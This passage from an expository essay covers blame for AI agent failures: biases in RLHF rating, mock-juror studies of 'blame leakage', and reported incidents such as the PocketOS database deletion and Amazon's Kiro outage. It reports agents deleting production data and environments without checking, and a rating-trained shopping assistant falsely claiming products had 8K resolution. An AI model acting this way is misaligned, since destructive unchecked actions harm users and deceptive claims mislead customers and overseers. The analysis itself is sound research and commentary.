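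The results were similar when another 80 people used only physical rewards and punishments or only words. The count of 36 relied on each person's own judgment of which mixtures a dog would accept, so the results don't just reflect people misjudging how a dog would weigh a scolding against praise. Many people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while others rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

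These participants saw isolated moves by different dogs, so they could not have noticed one cheating. In later experiments, people trained either one dog that improved over time or learners that actually responded to their feedback. Ho and colleagues report the same strong tendency to use rewards as signals in these experiments.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argued that feedback from other people works best when the learner treats it as information about the value of an action. It describes machines that tried to maximise the rewards people gave them and then unlearned their early training or picked up habits nobody wanted. People seem to expect punishment to work by conveying information too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as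 a harmful one if it communicates the message.

RLHF avoids part of this problem because developers use raters' choices as evidence of what the raters want when they train the reward model. But they then train the original model to maximise the reward model's scores. If raters condemn a failure very strongly to show that it matters, the reward model may give it an extremely low score, and the agent will then go to great lengths to avoid it. This is an inference from Ho and colleagues' experiments on teaching, which did not involve RLHF on language models.

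### What raters think the agent can do

A rater's choice can also depend on how capable she thinks the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take either a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is the better choice only if the car drives very well. A rater who sees a car drive the cliff road perfectly may prefer that route, but a car that learns from her choice and drives less precisely could go over the edge.

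To test the idea, researchers showed people a short video before asking for their preferences. One group saw a self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, with one clip faster and the other more cautious.

Dandekar and colleagues analyzed 46 people in each group and counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about ability can influence feedback, but it doesn't show that the influence is usually large.

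Choosing the cautious clip after seeing a crash can be reasonable, because a car that crashes should probably take fewer risks. It depends on whether the rater's belief about the car is accurate. Dandekar and colleagues examined this with simulated agents that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding cliffs. The agents made random moves 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and the simulated raters assumed one of those rates. In three of the four cases, the agent did best when the raters assumed the true rate. The agent with a 10% rate did best when the raters assumed it made no random moves.

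They also proved a limit on the damage to a simple kind of agent trained on error-free choices. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the rater's mistake.

The practical advice is to tell raters about the agent's known limits and show them representative examples of its current behaviour. Showing only good runs could make raters too trusting. A spectacular failure such as the PocketOS deletion is also unrepresentative, and a rater who has just read about it may trust the agent too little.

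This research is about ability, and people usually blame a lack of ability less than a lack of effort. But a rater who thinks an agent is incompetent and a rater who wants to punish it may both choose the cautious option, so we can't tell them apart from the choice alone.

### When raters make failure too expensive

An invented example shows how a wish to punish could change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent can either complete a task by itself or stop and ask the user first. Acting gains 5 points with a probability of 0.98 and loses 100 points with a probability of 0.02. Its expected value is:

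0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.9 − 2 = 2.9

Asking first is safe but takes the user's time, so it is worth only 1 point. The agent should act.

Now suppose raters are so annoyed by failures that they multiply the penalty by *m*. Acting appears to be worth 4.9 − 2*m*, and the ranking flips when this falls below 1:

4.9 − 2*m* = 1, so *m* = 1.95

| Penalty raters give a failure | Apparent value of acting | Value of asking | What the agent learns |
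|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the true loss) | 2.9 | 1 | To act |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 300 | −1.1 | 1 | To ask |

When raters triple the penalty, acting appears to be worth −1.1, and the agent learns to ask every time. Each unnecessary question wastes 1.9 points, the difference between 2.9 and 1. Slightly less than doubling the penalty is enough to have this effect, so even raters who aren't outraged can cause it.

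Lenient raters can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a failure loses 300 points, perhaps because it destroys a customer's records, but raters count it as a loss of 100 because the agent apologised well. Acting is worth −1.1 points but appears to be worth 2.9. The agent therefore learns to act when it should ask, and scores 2.1 points less per task than it would by asking. In this example, the same thing happens whenever raters count less than 65% of the true loss.

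In practice, nobody tells raters the true loss. If they give a failure a penalty of 300, they may be angry, or they may have noticed that the failure also harms people outside the company. Only the wider harm is a good reason for a high penalty, so developers should find out what the raters included in the penalty before reducing it.

Raters can also reach the same result by misjudging how often the agent fails. If they accept the true loss of 100 but think the chance of failure is *p*, they value acting at 5 − 105*p*. The ranking flips when their estimate of the failure rate passes about 3.8%. A rater who thinks the agent fails 5.8% of the time values acting at −1.1, the same as a rater who triples the penalty. If they only compare acting with asking, both raters prefer asking.

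No study found so far measures whether people who rate agents want to punish them, or whether that wish changes their ratings. The studies of teaching and of beliefs about ability show that feedback can reflect more than an estimate of value, but they did not measure anger or a wish to punish.

Researchers could test for it by asking raters to estimate the failure rate and the loss separately, and then to say which option they prefer. If a rater estimates 2% and 100 points but still wants the agent to ask, something else is influencing her. It might be ordinary caution about large losses, so the researchers would also need a group of angry raters, as in Goldberg's design. If that group gave the same estimates as everyone else but more often wanted the agent to ask, the wish to punish would be a likely reason.

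### When knowing the outcome helps

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), found that feedback improved when it took the outcome into account, even though outcome bias seems to be a good reason to hide from raters how a run ended. They studied shopping assistants that help a customer choose a product. Under ordinary RLHF, the rater scores the conversation as soon as it ends. Under RLHS, a model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater then scores the conversation with that information.

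The rating is delayed because an assistant can influence what the rater expects. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the available sets had it, while one trained with hindsight admitted that none did. The false claim can please a rater who hasn't yet seen the television, but it is less likely to once the rater knows what arrived.

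Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. "True utility" was −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
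| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally happy at first, but those with the first assistant were much less happy once they learned what they had bought.

This doesn't show that human raters can avoid outcome bias, because a language model stood in for them during training and people only tried out the finished assistants. The outcomes were also unusually informative because the assistant had the product details, so an unsuitable purchase was often good evidence of bad advice.

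The doctor's case in Baron and Hershey's experiments was different, because the students learned nothing new about the risks of operating from the patient's death. Hindsight helps raters when it reveals something the agent knew or could have checked, but when it reveals only how a known risk turned out, it leads them to treat bad luck as a bad decision.

Raters can give fair feedback on a gamble if they see enough of its results. In the invented example, raters who scored every run at its true value would give acting an average of 2.9, even with some runs scored at −100. The average becomes misleading if people mainly review failures. If raters saw every failure but only one success in ten, the average score for acting would fall to about −12.8, and the agent would learn to ask even though nobody exaggerated the penalty. The two options would look equal if raters saw every failure and about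 half the successes.

Simulation might also help raters judge gambles, because a developer can generate many outcomes of the same decision and show them all. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants judged negligence more consistently after reading both a good and a bad outcome. Nobody has tested whether showing several outcomes works for people who rate agents.

In the PocketOS case, a rater should learn that the deleted volume held production data, because the agent could have tried to check this before sending the command. She doesn't need to know that Railway later recovered the data.

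## How people divide blame between developers, users and the system

A rater can give an agent a low score for deleting a database, but the agent can't pay for the lost data. Someone else has to, and there are usually several candidates: the company that built the model, the company that deployed it, the user who assigned the task, and sometimes the victim. Psychologists and economists have tested how people choose among them, but only with invented harms or games played for real money, not with real agent failures.

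### Taking the AI off the list

An AI system can't be a defendant in a US court, so a juror who blames one has to move that blame to a person or a company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where 199 mock jurors, all US adults with university degrees, moved it. The jurors first learned to count an action as fault only if it showed a lack of care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

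Each juror then judged two of four invented cases. In every case, a single company had both developed and deployed the AI system. The experiment's "deployer" therefore combines the roles that Anthropic and Anysphere held separately in the PocketOS case.

One of the cases is a lot like the PocketOS deletion. The owner of an online electronics store manages a server he shares with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The store owner ignores two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The neighbour gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds someone else's data. The AI finds the server full and deletes old order records without asking. Most of them belong to the store, which loses $100,000.

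The jurors worked through three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the 100% again between the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns shares of fault into compensation, and divided the fault once more. Few made changes that would have mattered under those rules.

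Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both cases they judged, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Jurors did so in 37% of judgments about the deleted data and 40% of judgments about a leaked manuscript, compared with 16% and 10% in two cases where the deployer had not contributed to the harm.

Jurors who blamed the AI had different ideas of what they were blaming. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted data "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35%, but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. The second juror would presumably find it easier than the first to shift the AI's share of the blame to the company.

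The experiment also tested the Path Model, which predicted fairly well which party would get more of the fault, but not how much each would get. In the second phase, when a juror's answers about duty and ability counted more heavily against one party than another, the juror gave that party at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffling. The order of the shares is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

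### Two measures of blame leakage

Blame leakage occurs when people shift fault from an AI system onto its user or victim instead of the company behind it. Measuring it requires a benchmark for where the fault should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues used two.

The absolute benchmark gives the AI's whole share to the deployer. Call that share *a*, and let ΔV, ΔU and ΔD be the changes in the victim's, user's and deployer's shares between the first and second phases. Then:

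absolute leakage = ΔV + ΔU = *a* − ΔD

The proportional benchmark keeps the other parties' shares in the same ratio and scales them up to fill the gap. A party that began with a share *s* should end with 100*s* ÷ (100 − *a*). If E is the amount by which a party's actual second share exceeds that figure, then:

proportional leakage = E(victim) + E(user) = −E(deployer)

Three jurors' answers show how the measures differ. All three judged the case of the leaked manuscript, in which an author emailed his unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The deployer trained the system on users' uploads by default, and the system later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. As a result, the author lost a $100,000 book deal. The jurors all began by assigning 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Leaving out the AI and scaling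 the other shares to total 100% gives 11.8% for the author, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the editor.

| Juror | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 (rounding) |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer, so there was no leakage. The figure in the last column is negative because the deployer took more than its proportional share. P099 wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and scaled up everyone's share, which counts as leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one. P033 gave the deployer none of the AI's points and removed ten of the deployer's own. If a court deducted the author's share of fault from his $100,000 loss, he would recover $90,000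 under P167's verdict and $75,000 under P033's.

The full results include every judgment in which a juror had assigned some fault to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage whenever the victim or the user exceeded the benchmark by more than a small tolerance.

| Who gained | Absolute measure (97 judgments) | Proportional measure (95 judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
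| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The second column omits two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up.

### What the two figures mean

The 73% is partly a result of arithmetic. A juror who removes the AI's share of blame and scales up the other shares in proportion will usually count as leaking, even though her view of how the others compare hasn't changed. Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether a company should answer for everything its AI system does, as an employer often does for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues describe that position but don't endorse it.

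The 27% figure doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does treat the AI as an independent party who happened to drop out, which is an odd way to think about a product. Still, the 26 judgments are stronger evidence of leakage, because scaling up can't explain them.

Some jurors may have changed their answers because they were asked twice, not because of what they learned in between. They could see their earlier answers, so they weren't just forgetting them, but people often revise a judgment when asked for it again. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task without learning anything new.

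It also had no group that divided the fault between three parties from the start, which would be the most useful comparison. Suppose jurors who never had the option of blaming the AI assigned the victim 12% of the fault on average. If jurors who first blamed the AI also ended at 12%, then offering the AI as an option did the victim no harm. If they ended at 20%, it would have cost victims money. The results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

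### When the only other suspect is a colleague

The mock jurors could divide blame among several parties. In the bank-team studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, 1,801 participants used sliders to divide responsibility for a mistake between only two, an employee and a colleague. The table gives the employee's average share out of 100. This share rises when the colleague is an AI, an effect the researchers call AI-Induced Human Responsibility.

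| Study | Employee | With a human colleague | With an AI colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 41 | 48 |
| Second, serious harm | Someone else | 51 | 65 |
| Second, minor harm | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| Third | The participant | 48 | 59 |
| Fourth | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
| Fourth | The participant | 45 | 56 |

In the first study, participants with an AI colleague took more responsibility than participants with a human colleague did, but still slightly less than half. They assigned the rest to the AI, so the result does not show that people blame the human more than the AI.

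Participants also had no slider for the bank that chose the AI or the company that developed it. Anyone who thought software couldn't be responsible for anything could hold only the employee responsible, and some of the extra responsibility might have gone to the developer if that had been an option. The effect could therefore be partly leakage, though nobody has tested this.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing the human as more autonomous. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that an AI colleague added. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have decided that the employee was responsible and then rated him as freer to match, as Alicke's idea of blame validation would predict. The third study tested whether people take on more responsibility because an AI colleague threatens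 their sense of worth, and found no sign of this.

### When the developer is in the story

Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had behaved badly to their two stories of an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one story, the user asked only for money, and the developer had not done enough security testing. In the other, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks. Participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

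| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| Same request, careless developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Same order, reckless developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |

When the user meant no harm, people blamed the developer more than the AI that did the hacking. They also blamed a developer who had skipped tests about as much as one who had ignored the results. These findings are evidence against the worry that people will blame an autonomous machine and forget its developer, at least when the story says what the developer did wrong.

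Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced blame on the user but not on the AI. The fall in the user's blame is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and it comes from comparing two experiments whose participants differed in average age by more than eight years. The version with a developer also left out a detail from the original story, that the user wanted the money for a political campaign. In an earlier experiment without the campaign, 50 people gave the user an average blame rating of 45, which makes the fall look smaller. The AI's blame also dropped by about five points, and the analysis found no reliable difference between its drop and the user's.

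However, one detail in the new story supports their conclusion. The user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. That should have increased the blame on him, but people blamed him less. A developer's carelessness probably does reduce the blame on a user who meant no harm, but it doesn't reduce the blame on a user who ordered the crime.

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) examined how closely people connect an AI with its developer. The 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to an AI or human therapist. Depending on the version, the therapist was warm, followed a script, or was uncaring. Participants rated the therapist, the clinician who had recommended the service, and either the AI's developer or the human therapist's trainer.

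In one experiment, people blamed an uncaring human therapist much more than his trainer or the clinician, but when an AI therapist was equally uncaring, blame did not differ reliably between the AI, its developer and the clinician. Qiao and colleagues suggest that people see a developer as more closely tied to an AI's behaviour than a trainer is to an employee's. That seems reasonable, because a developer designs how the system responds, while a trainer can't decide what a person will say on the phone. But each version of the story had only about 50 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

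People blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one, even though, when the therapist followed a script or was uncaring, they thought the human was better able to foresee the harm. Some objected to blaming software at all, and one wrote that it "cannot carry ANY culpability". Qiao and colleagues did not ask about the patient's responsibility because the subject was too sensitive, and their results therefore don't show whether people shifted any blame to her.

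### How a description of the AI moves blame

The same system can draw more or less blame depending on how a writer describes it. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), calls one possible result moral scapegoating, in which people blame one party less as they shift blame to another. In her second study, 163 people read about one or two wrongs committed by an AI, such as giving high-status people priority for Covid vaccines. Some read about a nameless program, while others read about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog, and loved Star Wars.

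People thought Tay had more of a mind and blamed him more, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not blame the programmer, the company or the government any less. A taste for hiking has nothing to do with who gets a vaccine, so an irrelevant detail changed people's judgment.

The company's blame did fall in the third study, where 101 people had to divide 100% of the responsibility between five parties in a story about a children's video service that showed violent clips to a three-year-old. When the story described the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player, people gave the AI more responsibility and the company less. Both differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for a change in one direction (p = 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company). Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, so a one-tailed test is hard to justify for the company.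 The story also said that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions, which are both relevant to blame.

Joo's first study, with 180 people, found the same pattern without varying how the AI was described. People who saw more of a mind in an AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less, but they too had to make the shares add up to 100%. In all three studies, the AI got less blame than the humans did. A humanlike description probably raises blame on an AI, but the evidence that it reduces blame on the company is weak.

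Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between mind perception and blaming the AI. The correlation was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and the true value of either could be zero. This is consistent with Joo, because the mock jurors described the AI systems they used every day, not the one in the case. Someone who sees no mind in her own chatbot might still respond to a story about Tony.

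Describing the AI as separate parts had a larger and more puzzling effect. Carro and Lagnado rewrote the bank story so that a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. People blamed the tool (79) somewhat more than the model (70). Blame on the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 in the original story and 45 in the version without the political campaign. Blame on the user who had ordered the hacking was again no lower, at 93.

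The two parts in the rewritten story did exactly what the single AI had done before, and the user's actions didn't change either. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over more components and leave less for the user. The longer description may also have made the AI's steps more vivid. Either way, an incident report that lists the model and the coding tool as separate parties may make the user seem less blameworthy than one that mentions only "the agent".

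### Who escapes punishment when money is at stake

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) studied punishment with real money rather than a questionnaire, where blaming someone costs the participant nothing. Participants in a laboratory solved up to ten picture puzzles in five minutes. They then chose whether to use their own score or delegate the task and use the delegate's score. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The chosen score affected a third person's pay, and that person could then reward or punish the participant who had made the choice by raising or lowering that participant's pay.

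The researchers programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room, and participants saw a chart of the results before choosing. Choosing the algorithm was therefore no more reckless than choosing a person, which removed one good reason to treat the two groups of delegators differently.

When the result was good, people who had delegated the work were treated the same whether they had used a machine or another participant. When it was bad, those who had used a machine were treated more leniently. People were about as willing to delegate to a machine as to a person, so they don't seem to have expected this advantage, and the experiment doesn't show that they chose machines to protect themselves.

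People can also shift blame by delegating to other people. Feier and his co-authors cite an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues that showed this, and one by Hill in which it worked even though the delegate had no real power. They also cite Strobel and Kirchkamp, who found no significant difference in how responsible or guilty people felt when they shared a decision with a machine rather than a person. A machine may therefore protect someone from other people's anger without making him feel less guilty.

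Kneer and Christen found nearly the opposite. In their story of the general who sends an aircraft, people held him more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The kind of failure may explain the difference. A human pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers has done a serious wrong and takes most of the blame, while someone who gets a picture puzzle wrong has only made a mistake. A human delegate may therefore shield the person who chose him only if he has done something people want to condemn. This is a guess from two very different experiments, one about money and the other about responsibility ratings.

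### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Much of the research can't test whether blaming a machine more means blaming people less, because the experimenters fixed the total amount of blame in advance. The mock jurors' allocations had to add up to 100%, as did those of participants in Joo's first and third studies. Nyilasy's sliders had the same effect. In such a study, a company's share can fall even if nobody thinks better of the company.

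Experiments in which people rate each party separately are more informative. In the bank story where the user asked only for money, the average ratings for the user and the AI added up to about 124. The total rose to about 187 when the story included a careless developer, and to about 177 when the AI was split into two parts. The user's rating fell in both cases. Qiao and colleagues also found that people blamed the three parties more overall when the therapist was an AI.

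When people blame one party more, they sometimes blame another less, but not always. Dawtry and Callan found that calling a machine an autonomous robot raised blame on it without lowering blame on the humans, and Joo found much the same when people could rate each party freely. Yet in Meier and colleagues' third study, people who blamed one party more did blame the other less. Adding another party to blame may mainly reduce blame on someone whose guilt was already doubtful. This fits the bank stories, where blame fell somewhat for the user who asked for money but not for the user who ordered a crime.

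When a court divides the cost of compensation among those responsible, their shares need to add up to 100%, because a victim who loses $100,000 should not normally collect more than that. The findings of a review meant to prevent the next failure don't need to add up this way. Forcing them to total 100% could make a serious mistake by the developer look smaller just because the user made one too.

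### Why the experiments disagree

Some study designs shift blame towards people and others shift it away, partly because participants know who made the mistake in some studies but not in others. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, the person deciding on a punishment knew that a machine had failed, and a known machine failure can excuse the person who relied on it. In the bank-team studies, nobody knew which colleague was at fault, so participants had to guess, and this seems to have led them to suspect the only human in the team.

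Whom people blame also depends on the options they are given. People readily blamed a developer when Carro and Lagnado included one and described it as careless. Nyilasy and colleagues offered only the employee and the AI. An organisation that investigates itself can narrow the options in the same way, without lying, by asking only which member of staff was using the system.

These explanations rest on comparisons between experiments that also differed in their stories, participants and questions. Researchers could test them with the bank-team story by telling some participants that the AI had made the mistake and not telling others who had. Half of each group could assign responsibility to the developer, and half could not. If the employee's share fell sharply whenever the developer was an option, having few others to blame would be a better explanation than the employee's supposed freedom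 to override the AI.

### Dividing the blame for the PocketOS deletion

In the PocketOS case, unlike in any of these experiments, Crane's company was both the user and the victim, so blame that spreads to either role falls on the same business. People could also blame three other companies, while Nguyen and colleagues studied only one.

Suppose a reviewer divides the blame as shown in the first column below (all numbers are invented). Her manager then tells her that the agent can't be at fault, so she crosses out the agent's share and scales up the others.

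| Party | First answer | After removing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 30 | – |
| Anysphere | 20 | 28.6 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 14.3 |
| Railway | 20 | 28.6 |
| Crane's company | 20 | 28.6 |

About 13 of the agent's 30 points go to Anysphere and Anthropic, the companies that supplied it. The other 17 go to Railway and Crane's company, although the reviewer has learned nothing new about either. Her leakage on the proportional measure is zero, even though Crane's company now has as large a share as Anysphere and twice Anthropic's.

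She would do better to ask why she gave the agent those 30 points. If it was because the agent never checked which environment the volume belonged to, the points should go to whoever could have made it check, probably Anthropic through training or Anysphere through an approval step. If it was because the agent had a token that could delete anything, Railway and Crane's company may deserve some of them. But she may already have counted the token in their original shares, in which case she would be blaming them for it twice.

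## How companies and the law assign responsibility

After a failure, a company often announces who or what was at fault before outsiders have seen the evidence. If someone sues, the law limits whom a court can hold responsible and which excuses a defendant can offer. Unlike most of the experiments, these cases involve real harm, but much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies, anonymous employees or claims not yet proved in court.

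### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even though she barely controls the system, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979:

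1. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as its designers intended.
2. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained out.
3. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this.
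4. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water. They judged it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They turned off the emergency pumps.

More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error and leaves out other people's. Engineers had designed a control room that misled its users, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. A presidential commission recommended designing controls around the people who use them, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

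Regulators can create a crumple zone before any accident happens. A US aviation rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software controls most of a typical flight. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot is considered to have failed. An approval button can similarly leave the user to take the blame when an AI agent fails.

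Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators take too much of the blame. She also describes an exception, in which the press blamed the computer. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain.

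Elish infers that operators are most at risk of being blamed when the news breaks quickly and they seem to have been able to act. Both were true of Jer Crane. He announced the PocketOS deletion a day after it happened, and his company had left the token in a file. Some of the blame he received may still have been fair.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon makes and sells a coding agent called Kiro. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. The interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. This account comes from The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited people familiar with the matter.

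Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. But a senior employee, describing two outages, had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the second outage never happened.

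Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or none. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete it. An engineer with the same access might have repaired the fault less drastically. To find out whether the agent mattered, investigators would have to compare how often Kiro and human engineers choose deletion when they face that fault, and Amazon's statement includes no such comparison.

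Calling the outage an "AI error" would be incomplete too. Somebody gave the engineer's role those permissions, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon did not require a colleague to review the changes. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. There is no evidence that this goal affected the engineer's decision.

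### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting about the failures originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, reported that this line was removed before the meeting. Roytburg also describes a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

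Amazon answered that only one of the failures involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

Amazon's own description contradicts the claim "unrelated to AI". If the engineer would not have made the change without the tool's advice, the advice was a cause, though not the only one, and it may not have been anyone's fault.

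Amazon's denial also doesn't cover everything in the deleted line. Amazon was talking about one week of failures, while the line was about a pattern that had begun months earlier, so both could be correct. The reason for the deletion is unclear, because an editor might remove the same line to hide an embarrassing finding or to correct an exaggerated one.

Listing the causes separately shows how little either label covers:

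| Outage | Reported cause | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | The agent chose to delete the environment | The team that builds Kiro |
| Kiro | The engineer's role had excessive permissions | Whoever set up or assigned the role |
| Kiro | Nobody had to review the change | The managers who set the rules |
| Retail | A wiki page was out of date | The page's owners |
| Retail | The AI tool drew bad advice from the page | The team that built or configured the tool |
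| Retail | The engineer followed the advice | The engineer |
| Retail | One mistake could spread widely | The teams that run the retail systems |

Only one of the seven is clearly a mistake by the person using the tool. The AI's own behaviour accounts for two.

Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation, because it sells Kiro to other companies. The employees who spoke to reporters may also have had motives, such as resentment at being pushed to use AI. Amazon's remedies are more informative than either side's motives. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company added "controlled friction" to software changes on about 335 critical retail systems for 90 days. If Amazon had thought the problem was solely one careless engineer, it would have had little reason to slow down changes to hundreds of systems. Amazon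 denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### Public blame as a signal

Many social scientists regard blaming a machine as scapegoating that protects the executives and engineers whose decisions shaped it. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in PNAS, Killoran and Park (2026) accept this danger but think the public's blame contains useful information. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible. They argue that when people blame one anyway, institutions should ask what they can learn from the complaint about the people and rules around the system.

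Killoran and Park's main example is a class action that families of deceased patients filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth, a US health insurer. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Their doctors had approved care after a hospital stay, and the families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied it. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still going on in April 2026.

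The 90% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it may not match the error rate for all denials. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of them, and 90 of those appeals succeed. Those 90 denials were wrong, but we don't know how many of the 9,900 unappealed denials were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower than 90%. It could also be high, since sick people may give up on good claims.

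Killoran and Park sort the ways people blame AI into three kinds:

| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What may have failed | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Nobody explained the system well enough | Make the system easier to understand |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system took over decisions that people should make | Give people back the power to intervene |
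| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | The outcome broke an ethical or safety norm | Review the rules for using the system, as well as the technology |

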